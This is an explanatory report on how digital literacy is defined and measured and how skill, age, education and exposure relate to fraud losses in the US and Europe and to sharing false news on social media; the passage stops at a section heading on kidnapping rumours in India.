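# Digital literacy and who advanced AI can deceive or exploit

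## What digital literacy is and how it bears on harm

Digital literacy is the ability to operate digital tools, judge what they show and understand how they work. People need it to bank, shop, deal with public offices and keep in touch. They also need it to stay safe. People who could use a device but couldn't tell what was going on behind it have repeatedly fallen for scams and rumours, or been harmed by careless product launches. Advanced AI adds to these risks with fluent scam messages, cloned voices and chatbots that people come to trust. The least skilled may suffer most, but AI could also narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users by fooling everyone, or move the harm to groups that have so far escaped it.

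Researchers need a definition they can measure to tell these outcomes apart, but Guess and Munger, in *Digital literacy and online political behavior*, found little consensus on definitions or measures. The three-part definition above is one of several options. Its advantage is that it separates abilities that one person often has to very different degrees.

### Three abilities that come apart

Many people can use a tool without being able to judge what it gives them. *Performance-Based Measurement of eHealth Literacy*, a review of ways to test how well people use online health information, gives the example of committed followers of the antivaccine movement, many of whom have spent hours searching the web. That practice may make them feel fluent, and people can easily mistake how quickly they found information for how reliable it is.

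People can also lack technical skill but recognise a scam. A retired bank clerk who cannot install an app may still delete a text message saying to move savings to a "safe account", after hearing similar stories from customers for thirty years. Others may understand how a system works but lack the judgment and skill to use it well. A student may be able to explain that a social network ranks posts by the reactions they attract, yet share a false post because it flatters the student's own side, and never find the setting that would have hidden it.

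Teaching people to use digital tools may do little to make them more cautious. In *Empowerment or Exposure?* (2026), a study of 1,583 Chinese people aged 60 and over, those with higher digital skills trusted strangers more, and the link was strongest for mobile payment and problem-solving skills. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because trusting people take up payment apps sooner. The study also relied on what people said about strangers in general and did not record whether anyone lost money. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that people become warier as they gain experience with a phone.

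### How researchers measure it

The easiest way to measure digital literacy is to ask people what they know. In the survey that Guess and Munger adapted from an older internet skills scale, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well they understand ten terms, including "spyware", "wiki", "hashtag" and "phishing" (a message made to look like it comes from a trusted sender, to get a click, a password or money). The questions take about a minute and fit into any questionnaire, but nobody checks the answers, and a list of fashionable words soon goes out of date.

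Official statisticians ask about activities instead. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, sorts them into five areas: information and data literacy, communication and collaboration, content creation, problem solving, and safety. Anyone who has done at least one activity in every area counts as having at least basic skills. Eurostat's *Skills for the digital age* (2024) calls the result a proxy, since it assumes that people who have done an activity have the skill to do it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, uses the same five areas and asks about the previous three months. Two activities in each area put a person above the basic level.

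ITU's *Internet users' digital skills uneven* (2025) defends this approach by arguing that people's ratings of their own skills may be subjective. The approach only partly solves that problem, because people still report the activities themselves. The all-five rule also groups together people with very different skills. Someone who emails, banks and searches with ease but reports no activity in one area falls below "basic", as does someone who can barely send a message.

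The third method is to set people a task and watch. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) does this in its Survey of Adult Skills, which covers ages 16 to 65. The part closest to digital literacy is "adaptive problem solving", which OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* defines as reaching a goal in a changing situation where no method of solution is immediately available. People cannot raise their score on a test like this by overstating their skills, but the test is expensive, covers few skills, and leaves out everyone over 65. A good score also does not show that a person would spot a forged bank page.

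People's ratings of their own abilities weakly predict how they perform on tests. *Performance-Based Measurement of eHealth Literacy* cites a classic analysis of 55 studies in which the average correlation between the two was 0.29, which means self-ratings accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in performance.

The most useful check on the European indicator comes from Poland. *ICT skills measurement in social surveys* (Palczyńska and Rynko, 2020) draws on interviews from 2014 and 2015 with 3,896 people who had used a computer. They first answered Eurostat's questions about what they had ever done on a computer, and later in the interview they tried three of the tasks: moving a file, copying and pasting text, and using a simple formula in a spreadsheet. Nearly three quarters managed each of the first two, but only 24% managed the spreadsheet formula. Among those who said they had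 used spreadsheet formulas before, the figure was still only 32%. That shortfall is large, even though some people had perhaps forgotten how to use formulas and working on an interviewer's unfamiliar laptop probably made the tasks harder.

Overclaiming was also more common among the young. Of the people who failed the spreadsheet task, 85% of those aged 19 to 24 had claimed the experience, against 35% of those aged 66 to 68. Palczyńska and Rynko suspect social pressure, in that people in groups with a reputation for skill feel they ought to have it. Combining those who passed and failed, roughly 89% of the youngest group claimed the skill and 35% had it, compared with about 38% and 5% of the oldest group. A survey of claims would have shown an age gap of some 50 percentage points, instead of the 30 found by the test, and would have missed that most of the youngest group failed.

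Older people also overrate their digital skills. Marzan, Stamate and Spiru (2024), in *Digital Competence Among Older Adults*, asked 51 patients of a Bucharest clinic to rate themselves on 44 tasks and then had them attempt the same tasks. On average, the patients gave themselves 52 points out of 88 and earned 45. The two scores did not differ significantly on tasks about staying safe and legal online, but a sample of 51 people from one clinic is weak evidence that they match.

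### Who has the skills

Access is no longer the main obstacle in Europe. According to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 93% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU went online at least once a week in 2025, while 40% lacked basic digital skills. So at least 33% of this age group uses the internet every week without having those skills. The EU wants 80% of people to have them by 2030. Misheva (2026), in *State of the Digital Decade 2026*, reports a projection that only 68% will have them by then and that the target will not be met until 2037.

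The share of people with basic digital skills varies widely by country. The Netherlands led in 2025 with 84%, and Romania was last with 31.8%, according to Dumitrescu's *Eurostat*, a news article on the same release. Large differences remain among young people. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus trails EU average in young people's digital skills* (2026) gives 92.1% for Denmark and 52.8% for Bulgaria among Europeans aged 16 to 24, so a young Bulgarian is less likely to have basic skills than a randomly chosen Dutch person.

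Outside Europe, only eight countries have reported overall skill levels to the ITU, and the share of their internet users with at least basic skills ranges from 16% to 74%. TV Tech's *ITU*, an article on the agency's 2025 statistics, reports that only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94% in high-income countries.

The most recent EU-wide figures for both age and education are from 2023. Eurostat found that 70% of people aged 16 to 24 had at least basic digital skills, compared with 28% of those aged 65 to 74. The shares were 80% for people with high formal education and 34% for those with little or none. The education gap, at 46 points, was slightly larger than the 42-point age gap. It also varied by country, from 66 points in Portugal to 12 in Estonia.

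These surveys stop at age 74, but France's statistical office also covered older people. *One in three people lack digital skills* (Guilloton, 2026) found that 82% of French people aged 75 and over lacked basic digital skills in 2025. That includes 49% of the age group who did not use the internet, so many online frauds could not reach them, though a phone call still could. The other 33% were online without basic skills.

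Figures by income are scarcer. Misheva notes that people from poorer backgrounds and people in rural areas have lower digital skills. In France, 22.4% of students and apprentices had weak digital skills or none, and Insee, the statistical office, names their parents' standard of living as the main explanation.

The OECD's test shows a similar pattern without relying on self-reports. In the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, 29% of adults scored at the two lowest levels in adaptive problem solving. Average scores ranged from 218 in Chile to 276 in Finland and Japan, on a scale of 0 to 500. Adults with a university-educated parent scored 42 points higher than those whose parents had not finished upper secondary school, which is nearly three-quarters of the gap between Finland and Chile.

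### Why age is a poor stand-in

Nearly every survey records age and few record digital skill, so researchers often use age as a proxy for it. But age is also linked to other factors, some of which raise the risk of loss and others lower it. Older people have had longer to build up savings, more of them live alone, some face cognitive decline, and as a group they do less online.

Older internet users are less likely to bank or shop online, which gives fraudsters fewer openings. According to Eurostat, 61% of internet users aged 65 to 74 banked online in 2025, compared with 78% of those aged 25 to 64. For online shopping, the share was 55% in the older group and 84% among people aged 16 to 24. But savings increase the amount a successful fraud can take.

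The evidence on cognition and mood is real but unsettled. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found no evidence that older adults were more common than others among victims of online fraud. It also cites British figures in which people over 55 reported losing nearly twice as much per incident as the youngest victims. The two findings are compatible, but someone who saw only the second might conclude that older people fall for more scams.

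Most of the research that Shang and colleagues reviewed attributes susceptibility to cognitive decline, where susceptibility is the chance that a person who encounters a deception acts on it. In one study, susceptibility had a modest correlation of −0.30 with overall cognition. Depression also raised susceptibility. Some researchers argue, however, that experience and caution make up for declining memory. The review's search ended in May 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, so the review doesn't cover scams written by current AI.

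Older users also differ from one another. *You're Never Too Old to Be Scammed Online*, a University of Ljubljana paper, sorts 784 participants in a British study, all aged 65 or over, into five profiles based on what they knew and needed in online security. The participants were already digitally literate and were recruited through an online platform, so older people as a whole surely vary more. Recruiting participants this way is a weakness across the field. *Accessibility and Generalizability* (Munger, Gopal and colleagues, 2021) points out that experiments on internet use often leave older people out.

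Older Americans visit more unreliable news sites than younger ones, but the cause may not be an inability to tell good sites from bad. *It's not digital illiteracy* (Dolan, 2024) reports on a study that traced the habit to stronger partisan loyalty instead. Classes in spotting fakes would do little for readers who already have that skill.

How much the age gap in digital skills narrows as today's middle-aged grow old depends on its cause. The OECD warns that a single survey cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of belonging to a particular generation. If the gap is mostly generational, people who are now 50 will keep their skills as they age, and a forecast based on today's older people will miss this change. Guilloton attributes most of the recent improvement among French people over 75 to this kind of generational replacement. Any part of the gap caused by cognitive decline will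 remain.

### Deception, exploitation and AI literacy

Deception means leading someone to believe something false. Persuasion means changing what someone thinks or does by any means, including sound argument, so much of it is harmless. Exploitation means gaining at someone's expense by using their weaker understanding or position, and it does not require a lie. For example, a lending app can exploit first-time borrowers without deceiving them by stating a ruinous fee in full but in terms they cannot follow. Better judgement helps protect people from forged messages, but it does less for a borrower who understands the fee and has nowhere else to borrow.

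AI literacy is knowing what AI systems can do, how they produce output and where they fail. An AI-literate person knows that software can imitate a relative's voice and that a chatbot may state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. The official indicators were not designed to measure AI literacy. Misheva observes that the EU's 80% target predates the spread of AI and that progress on AI literacy remains limited, so Europe could meet the target while people still lack the competence they need.

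Statisticians do measure how many people use AI. In 2025, Eurostat found that 65% of recent internet users aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI tools, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. In France, Guilloton found that use was largely confined to people who already had digital skills. But use is a poor guide to literacy, because people can try a tool without learning to use it well. It is also a poor guide to exposure, because a chatbot can mislead only the people who talk to it, while a caller using a voice clone (AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person) can reach anyone with a telephone.

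### From skill to loss

A simple formula keeps these influences apart:

**expected loss per person = contacts × chance of falling for each × loss per victim × share not recovered**

Contacts measure exposure, here the number of scam attempts that reach a person in a year. The chance of falling for each is susceptibility. The last factor is the part of the money that banks, police or refund rules fail to bring back. Consider two invented groups:

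| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per year | 20 | 8 |
| Chance of falling for each | 1% | 0.8% |
| Loss per victim | $400 | $900 |
| Share not recovered | 50% | 80% |
| **Expected loss per person** | **$40** | **about $46** |

People in group Y encounter fewer scams than people in group X and fall for them less often, but they lose more money for good. Group X has about 20 successful scams a year for every 100 people, compared with 6 in Y, so which group looks worse off depends on whether we count victims or money lost. Published loss figures by age, including the American ones, can mislead in the same way when they leave out the separate factors.

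Digital literacy affects more than one term in the formula, and it can increase harm as well as reduce it. It should make people less likely to fall for a scam, and it may help them call the bank sooner if they do. But a person who learns to use more services also gives fraudsters more ways to reach them. If a course doubles how often fraudsters contact someone, it has to cut that person's susceptibility by more than half to reduce their expected harm, all else equal.

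The example also shows that protection can work without any change in skill. If a refund rule gave group Y the same 50% recovery as X, Y's expected loss would drop from $46 to about $29. Training alone would match that only if it cut Y's chance of falling for each scam by more than a third, from 0.8% to 0.5%, and the improvement lasted.

The formula treats the factors as independent, but fraudsters may well return to people who have paid once, which raises contacts and losses together. It gives an average, although most people in either group lose nothing in a given year and a few lose a great deal. A loss of forty-six dollars also matters more to a day labourer without savings than to a pensioner who has some. The formula also counts only money. Its first two factors still apply to a false rumour or bad medical advice from a chatbot, but the resulting harm may be an assault or an illness,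 which a refund cannot reverse.

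## Internet fraud in the United States, by age

American complaint records only partly support the common belief that online fraudsters mainly catch older people who don't understand the technology. Older people are the main victims when measured by money lost, but not by the number of people who lose it. A lack of technical skill explains their losses in only a few kinds of fraud.

The records come from two agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, runs a complaints database called Consumer Sentinel and reports to Congress each year on fraud against people aged 60 and over. The FBI runs the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Both rely on voluntary complaints.

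### A few very large losses

In October 2026, the FTC told Congress that older Americans had reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, up from about $600 million in 2020. Only about 46% of fraud reports included an age, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). Older people accounted for about 470,000 of the reports that gave an age, and about 123,000 of those described a loss.

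According to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026), the 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more account for 70% of the total losses. They lost an average of roughly $310,000 each, compared with about $8,000 for the other older victims. Both averages are far above the typical loss, since most victims reported losing less than $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026).

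Large losses also explain most of the fivefold rise in older people's reported losses since 2020. The previous edition, the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), shows that the number of older people reporting any loss rose by 59% between 2020 and 2024, while the money they reported losing rose by about 300%. Reports of losses under $10,000 grew by 39%, and reports of losses over $100,000 by 351%. Fraudsters seem to have become much better at taking very large sums from a few thousand people, although people with large losses may also have become more willing to report them.

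### Fewer victims, bigger losses

After adjusting for the size of each age group, the FTC found that people aged 60 and over reported losing money to fraud less often than people aged 18 to 59 in 2024, as in earlier years. Those who did lose money lost more, with a median loss of $900 for people aged 60 and over and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over. Older adults were also nearly twice as likely as younger ones to report a six-figure loss.

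About 74% of older people's fraud reports were about attempts in which they lost no money, and they filed such reports at a much higher rate than younger adults. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding losses, more likely to report a near miss, or both. Being more likely to report near misses would not explain why they report fewer losses. They may also encounter fewer scams or not report the ones that succeed.

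Wealth is a likely reason for the larger losses. Baby boomers, now in their sixties and seventies, hold about 51% of US wealth, compared with 11% for millennials (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* gives internet crime totals for every age group. The averages in the last column are losses divided by all complaints, including those that involved no loss.

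| Age | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

People over 60 filed the most complaints and lost the most money, partly because their age group spans several decades and most of the others span one. Americans over 60 outnumber those in their fifties roughly two to one, so the two groups lost about the same amount per person, and the older group filed fewer complaints per person. The average loss rises steadily from the youngest group to the oldest, with no jump at 60. Savings tend to grow with age and digital skills tend to fall, so the totals alone cannot show whether savings or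 skills matter more.

Complaints from people over 60 rose by 37% from 2024, and their losses rose by 59%. Press reports sometimes mistakenly give 37% as the rise in losses. The figures are easy to confuse because people over 60 also accounted for about 37% of all losses reported to the FBI, according to the news site CyberScoop. AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, correctly puts the rise in losses at about 60%.

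The FBI's total for older people is more than twice the FTC's. The FTC leaves FBI complaints out of its age comparisons because the two agencies use different age bands. Some victims may complain to both, so adding the totals could count some losses twice.

### Which frauds depend on not understanding a device

The types of fraud people report are better evidence of their digital skill than the totals are. In the table below, the second column compares the population-adjusted rates at which older and younger people reported losses to the FTC in 2024. The third and fourth columns use FBI figures for 2025, when people over 60 filed 20% of all complaints.

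| Type of fraud | Older people's likelihood of reporting a loss, relative to younger people's | Over-60s' share of complaints | Over-60s' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech support | 5 times | 45% | $1,041 million |
| Prizes and lotteries | 2.7 times | 50% | $136 million |
| Romance | 1.4 times | 44% | $584 million |
| Government impersonation | 1.4 times | 27% | $413 million |
| Investment | Much lower | 23% | $3,519 million |
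| Online shopping | Much lower | 17% | $127 million |
| Jobs | Much lower | 12% | $79 million |

*The agencies define some types differently. The FBI's nearest match for online shopping is goods that buyers never received or sellers never got paid for, and its romance category includes callers who pose as relatives.*

Tech support scams fit the common belief best. In one case the FTC describes, a message popped up on an older person's computer with a number for the "Microsoft Help Desk". The person who answered said that someone had made an unauthorised transaction and that the victim's email and phones were no longer secure. The victim then wired $49,500 to a fraudster's account, but the FBI got the money frozen. Someone who knew that any web page can display an alarming message would probably have closed it. That knowledge helps less once the victim is on the phone, because the caller's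 story about money in danger works just as well on people who have never owned a computer.

Ignorance of technology may also help fraudsters collect the money. Callers posing as a bank often tell people to keep their savings "safe" by putting cash into a Bitcoin machine, which sends it to the fraudster as cryptocurrency. A victim who understood this would have a good reason to stop. People over 60 filed 46% of the FBI complaints involving these machines and reported two-thirds of the losses.

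Prize scams don't depend on such a misunderstanding. A person who pays a "fee" to collect lottery winnings has trusted a false promise that fraudsters were making by post long before the internet. Romance scams depend mainly on trust and affection. Knowing that a sender can fake an email address helps people spot government impersonation, but those scams also rely heavily on fear of the authorities. Phone scams can reach people who are not online. Among people aged 80 and over, scams that began with a phone call produced by far the most reports and the largest losses.

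Investment scams, the most expensive kind, require a fair amount of technical skill from victims but exploit their inability to judge what the screen shows. The FBI describes how fraudsters make contact by text, social media or dating app, move the conversation to a messaging service and steer the victim to a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits, and when the victim tries to withdraw them, the fraudsters demand taxes and fees. Someone who cannot install an app or buy cryptocurrency may never get that far without help.

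Tech support scams accounted for 13% of losses among people over 60 in the FBI's figures, and investment scams accounted for 45%. In the FTC's 2024 data, the tech support share was about 7%. Even if every older American learned to ignore fake virus warnings, most of the money would still be at risk.

Younger people are more likely to lose money when they shop or look for work, which they do more online. They also suffer harms that barely show up in loss totals. People in their twenties filed about 22,000 complaints with the FBI about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images, compared with about 6,000 from people over 60. Those in their twenties lost a relatively small amount, about $7 million, but the shame and fear can be severe.

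### What the complaints leave out

Most victims never complain to an agency, so the FTC has to estimate how much fraud it misses. FTC economist Devesh Raval used victim records from nine of the agency's cases to check how many victims had filed a complaint. The share was 2.0% in cases with an average loss below $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

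For its high estimate, the FTC applies these two rates to all losses. A rate of 6.7% implies that the true total is about 15 times the reported one. For its low estimate, the FTC applies the same rates to losses under $10,000 but assumes that victims report every larger loss. For older people in 2024, losses under $10,000 come to about $5 billion under both methods. Larger losses add another $5 billion in the low estimate, for a total of $10.1 billion, and about $76 billion in the high estimate, for a total of $81.5 billion.

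Almost all of this difference comes from the unknown share of people with large losses who report them. If a quarter did so, the total would be about $25 billion. For 2025, Rijo gives a range from $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, a factor of nine. The range is so wide because losses of $10,000 or more make up over 90% of the money reported, and the FTC has no measured reporting rate for losses of that size.

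Old and young people may also report fraud at different rates, which complicates comparisons between age groups. In 2024, relatives, carers or other people filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, compared with about 2% for people in their thirties. The median loss in the reports others filed for the 80-and-over group was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the group as a whole. Relatives probably step in mostly when a loss is large, which would make the typical loss among the oldest victims look bigger than it is.

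Other evidence suggests that complaint data miss a larger share of older victims than of younger ones. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* (Parti, 2023) found that, in a survey of 2,589 Americans in October 2020, victims aged 55 and over were less likely than younger ones to report a scam. Filing a complaint online also takes some digital skill. After the FTC made its complaints website easier to use, older people's share of reports rose more than any other age group's, although some of them may just have started giving their age. If older victims report less often, their true rate of loss is closer to younger people's than the FTC's figures suggest.

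### Exposure and susceptibility

Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying the general population. Parti cites a review of 12 studies in which about one in 18 older adults without cognitive impairment experienced financial fraud in a year. Such a figure still depends on both how often people encounter fraud attempts and how likely they are to fall for them.

The most detailed comparison by age comes from Europe. *Consumer Fraud against Older Adults in Digital Society* (Kemp and Erades Pérez, 2023) analysed telephone interviews from 2019 with 26,735 people in the 28 countries then in the EU. Interviewers asked whether people had experienced any of nine kinds of fraud in the previous two years. A call from someone posing as a bank and asking for personal details counted even if the respondent hung up, so the answers mainly measure exposure to attempted fraud.

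By this measure, 47% of people aged 65 and over had experienced fraud, compared with 57% of those aged 18 to 34 and 62% of those aged 35 to 49. The gap was much wider for online fraud, which 18% of the oldest group and about 40% of each of the two youngest groups had experienced.

Kemp and Erades Pérez also compared people who used the internet and shopped online equally often, adjusting for factors such as education and gender. In this comparison, the order reversed for fraud in general, and people aged 18 to 34 had 34% lower odds of experiencing it than people aged 65 and over. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The difference was largest for impersonation scams. But the younger groups remained more exposed to online fraud.

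These results do not show that older Europeans are the main victims. They suggest that going online less protected older people, and that they may lose some of this protection as they shop online more. The interviews took place before the pandemic, so some of that change has probably already happened.

About three-quarters of the people who had experienced fraud lost no money (80% in the oldest group and 72% in the youngest). With one incident counted per person, these figures and the exposure rates imply that roughly 9% of all people aged 65 and over lost money, compared with 16% of those aged 18 to 34. But older people who had experienced fraud were more likely to feel angry or embarrassed, and 8% of them said that it had harmed their physical health, compared with 5% of the youngest group.

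In the same survey, people who went online less than once a week had 34% lower odds of encountering online fraud than daily users who shopped online equally often, but 84% higher odds of losing money when they did encounter it. If we apply these differences to the survey's average rates, about 8% of daily users and 9% of infrequent users would lose money, so lower exposure and higher susceptibility roughly cancel out. In practice, infrequent users probably also shop online less, which would reduce their exposure further. General education offered no similar protection against losses, and people with little schooling had the lowest odds of losing money once they encountered an online fraud.

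An American study that Parti reviews also distinguishes being targeted from becoming a victim. Researchers telephoned 2,000 people over 60 in Arizona and Florida and found that more educated people were more likely to be the target of an attempted fraud. The factors that raised the risk of becoming a victim included greater age, poor self-control and belonging to a minority group, but not education. Buying things remotely raised both risks.

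Parti's own survey comes closer to measuring digital literacy, since it includes a question about how familiar people are with computers. In both age groups, victims of online fraud rated their familiarity higher than non-victims did. Older people with full-time jobs were also more likely to be victims than retired people. One explanation is that people who are comfortable with computers spend more time online and so encounter more fraudsters. Another is that they overestimate their ability to spot a scam and take less care. Parti's data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but another study in the review supports the first. Younger and more educated people in that study were more often the targets of internet fraud, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for time online and online shopping.

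Digitally skilled people may also protect others. Older people in Hong Kong focus groups relied partly on friends with better digital skills to avoid scams (Lam, Lau and colleagues, 2026, *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*).

The evidence that skill increases exposure is weaker than it looks. Parti relied on self-rated skill, which predicts tested ability poorly, and drew participants from online survey panels that miss people who rarely use the internet. The least skilled may also fail to recognise scams, in which case they cannot report them to researchers. Kemp and Erades Pérez found that people who never avoided suspicious links reported less online fraud than people who always avoided them, but were more likely to lose money when they encountered fraud. Cautious people may notice more of the attempts against them. Surveys like these may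 therefore exaggerate how much more often fraudsters reach skilled people and miss some of the losses among the unskilled.

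## False news on Facebook and WhatsApp, and lessons in spotting it

Unlike the victim of an investment scam, someone who falls for a false news story often loses nothing but may pass it on, and the person it hurts may never have seen it. Digital skill could therefore help by making people believe fewer false stories and spread fewer of them. There is fairly good evidence that it reduces belief but only weak evidence that it reduces sharing, which limits what we can expect from lessons in digital literacy.

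### Who spread it in the United States

The best-known evidence comes from the 2016 US presidential election. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) looked at what people had posted on Facebook instead of asking what they remembered posting. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 3,500 Americans during the campaign and, after the vote, asked them for temporary access to their profiles. The researchers matched 1,191 people to their profiles, about 44% of the Facebook users in the survey, and checked the links these people had posted against a list of websites that published fabricated news.

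More than nine in ten of the Facebook users studied had shared nothing from false-news sites. People over 65 had shared an average of 0.75 articles from them, compared with 0.26 in the next-oldest group. When education, ideology and the number of links a person posted were held constant, the over-65s shared nearly seven times as many false articles as people under 30. Age made no such difference to how much ordinary news people shared.

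Older users clearly shared more false news, but the sevenfold figure that later studies often repeat is too imprecise to base a forecast on. Only 101 people in the sample had shared any false news, and the paper's standard error is compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to 29. With a second list of sites, the ratio fell to between three and four.

Party mattered too: 18.1% of Republicans had shared false news, compared with 3.5% of Democrats. Most of the false stories that year favoured Donald Trump, so his supporters had far more of them to agree with. Guess and colleagues could not see people's news feeds, and older users may have shared more false stories partly because they saw more of them from friends.

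Thirteen of the 1,191 people, who had each shared five or more articles, made roughly half or more of all the shares. That group is too small to study, but Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, used data from the 2020 election to follow 664,391 registered voters who were active on the platform. A group of 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites.

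These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the average voter in the study. Women made up 59% of them and Republicans 64%. At most 7% were bots. The rest seem to have shared fake news by hand, mainly by retweeting other people's posts over and over. About one voter in twenty followed a supersharer, and supersharers shared about a quarter of the fake news available to those followers.

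The pattern on Facebook was similar that year. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (2024) traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared around the election. Misinformation spread more slowly than other posts and relied on a small number of active users. Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook* puts them at about 1% of users and describes them as older and more conservative than most. So a very small group accounts for much of the age gap in sharing, and the gap is weak evidence about the typical older person.

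### Why the sharers tend to be older

Guess and colleagues suggested two possible reasons. People now in their sixties or older may lack the digital literacy to judge what they find online, or weaker memory may make familiar falsehoods feel true. Other researchers have since studied both explanations, along with party loyalty and habit.

The most direct test of digital literacy measured belief and sharing separately. Sirlin, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Digital literacy is associated with more discerning accuracy judgments*, showed 1,341 American social media users a mix of true and false posts about politics and Covid-19. A randomly chosen group judged whether each headline was accurate, and the rest said whether they would share it. The researchers measured digital literacy with a set of questions about internet terms and comfort with technology, and a single question about how Facebook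 decides which news to show.

On both measures, more digitally literate people showed better discernment, the gap between how much someone believes true headlines and how much they believe false ones. This link held for supporters of both parties and for both topics, and it was about as strong as the link between discernment and analytical thinking. But more literate people were not reliably choosier about what they would share. Overall, participants said they would share 40% of the true headlines and 36% of the false ones, so accuracy hardly seemed to affect the decision.

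Sirlin and colleagues think people often don't consider accuracy when deciding what to share. If so, being good at judging it is of little use. They cite an experiment in which getting people to think about accuracy improved the quality of the Covid-19 news they said they would share, and a short lesson did no better.

These choices were hypothetical, though, and look very different from real behaviour. Participants said they would share more than a third of the false headlines they saw, whereas over 90% of the Facebook users in the 2016 study shared none. Survey participants see headlines they might never have come across otherwise, and ticking "share" has no social consequences for them. The result is a reason to doubt that literacy improves what people share, but it isn't conclusive.

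Results also depend on how researchers measure digital literacy and whom they test. Sirlin and colleagues took their questions about internet terms from Guess and Munger, who had found that these questions best predicted whether people could look up facts online, such as the name of Croatia's prime minister. Guess and Munger found the usual age gap in skills in a sample matched to the American population, but not on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, probably because using the site takes some skill.

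Studies have found, surprisingly, that older people are at least as good as younger ones at spotting false news. A meta-analysis of 31 American experiments found that they were better at it, according to the science news service idw. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?*, which covers the same analysis, reports that education made no difference. But studies comparing age groups have often recruited from sites like Mechanical Turk, so they may have tested unusually capable older people.

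*Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news* (Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler, 2024) reduced this problem by studying belief and behaviour in the same broad samples. It used three surveys from around the 2018 midterm elections, weighted to match the American population, with nearly 10,000 respondents. Of these, 4,484 also let the researchers record which websites they visited. Older people visited dubious news sites more often, and such sites made up a larger share of their news reading, so the extra visits were not just a result of reading more news. Yet people aged 60 and over were no worse than people under 30 at telling false headlines from mainstream ones.

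Older people were, however, more partisan. Respondents rated how warmly they felt towards each party on a 100-point scale, and the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was about 11 points wider among the over-60s than among the under-30s. Older people's judgements of headlines also depended more on which party a story favoured, and they were worse at telling mainstream news from "hyperpartisan" news, which is heavily slanted but not outright false. Lists of fake news sites often include outlets that publish both hyperpartisan and false stories, so some of the "fake news" that older people read and share is probably slanted rather than invented.

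Partisanship is only a partial explanation, however. In the regressions of Lyons and colleagues, people over 60 found false stories that flattered their own party about as believable as people under 30 did, but were more doubtful of other false stories. This helps explain which false stories older people share, but not why they share more of them, unless strong partisans also care less about accuracy or are keener to post about politics.

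The pattern extends beyond the United States. Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, tested 697 Brazilians and 1,716 Americans around their countries' 2022 elections, using headlines that included a false one about the Pope endorsing Donald Trump. Older participants had a stronger preference for news that favoured their own side, and differences in analytical thinking did not account for this. Age did not reliably predict how well people told true from false, either in what they believed or in what they said they would share. Brazil has roughly 30 political parties, as CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025) points out, so a two-party system can't fully explain older people's stronger preference for their own side's news.

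Thinking and partisanship may still be connected. Lyons told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that older people tend to save mental effort by relying on what they already know, and that in politics this knowledge is more likely to be partisan.

Memory seems to play a smaller part. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* (Lyons, 2023) measured this effect by age, using 8,730 people from the 2018 surveys. Participants rated eight headlines and then, a couple of weeks later, rated the same eight along with eight new ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, having seen a false headline before raised its rating by 0.05 among people under 30 and by 0.15 among people aged 60 and over.

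Even so, the older group found a repeated false headline less believable (1.98) than the younger group found a new one (2.04). In the older group, repeating a headline also had only about a third as much effect as the headline favouring their party. The effect of repetition would probably grow if someone saw the same rumour every day, but the surveys did not test this. Lyons suggests that lessons for older people should explain how repetition affects belief, and that platforms could shield them from repeated political advertising.

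Posting more does not explain much either. Guess and colleagues adjusted for the number of links people posted, and the heaviest posters were, if anything, less likely to share false news. Habit might matter more than volume. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) argues that platforms reward people with attention until they share almost automatically. According to Madrid (2023), the 15% of participants with the strongest habits shared 30% to 40% of the false news in the paper's studies. But Transparent Replications' *Report #12* lists many problems that came up in an attempt to reproduce one of those studies from its original data and code. And habit would explain the age gap only if older users had stronger habits.

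Party loyalty is the best supported of these explanations, but low digital literacy remains possible. The surveys used by Lyons and colleagues did not measure digital literacy, and Sirlin and colleagues did not observe what people actually shared. A convincing test would measure both digital literacy and actual sharing in the same people, and include enough of the rare heavy sharers to draw conclusions about them.

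### The kidnapping rumours in India

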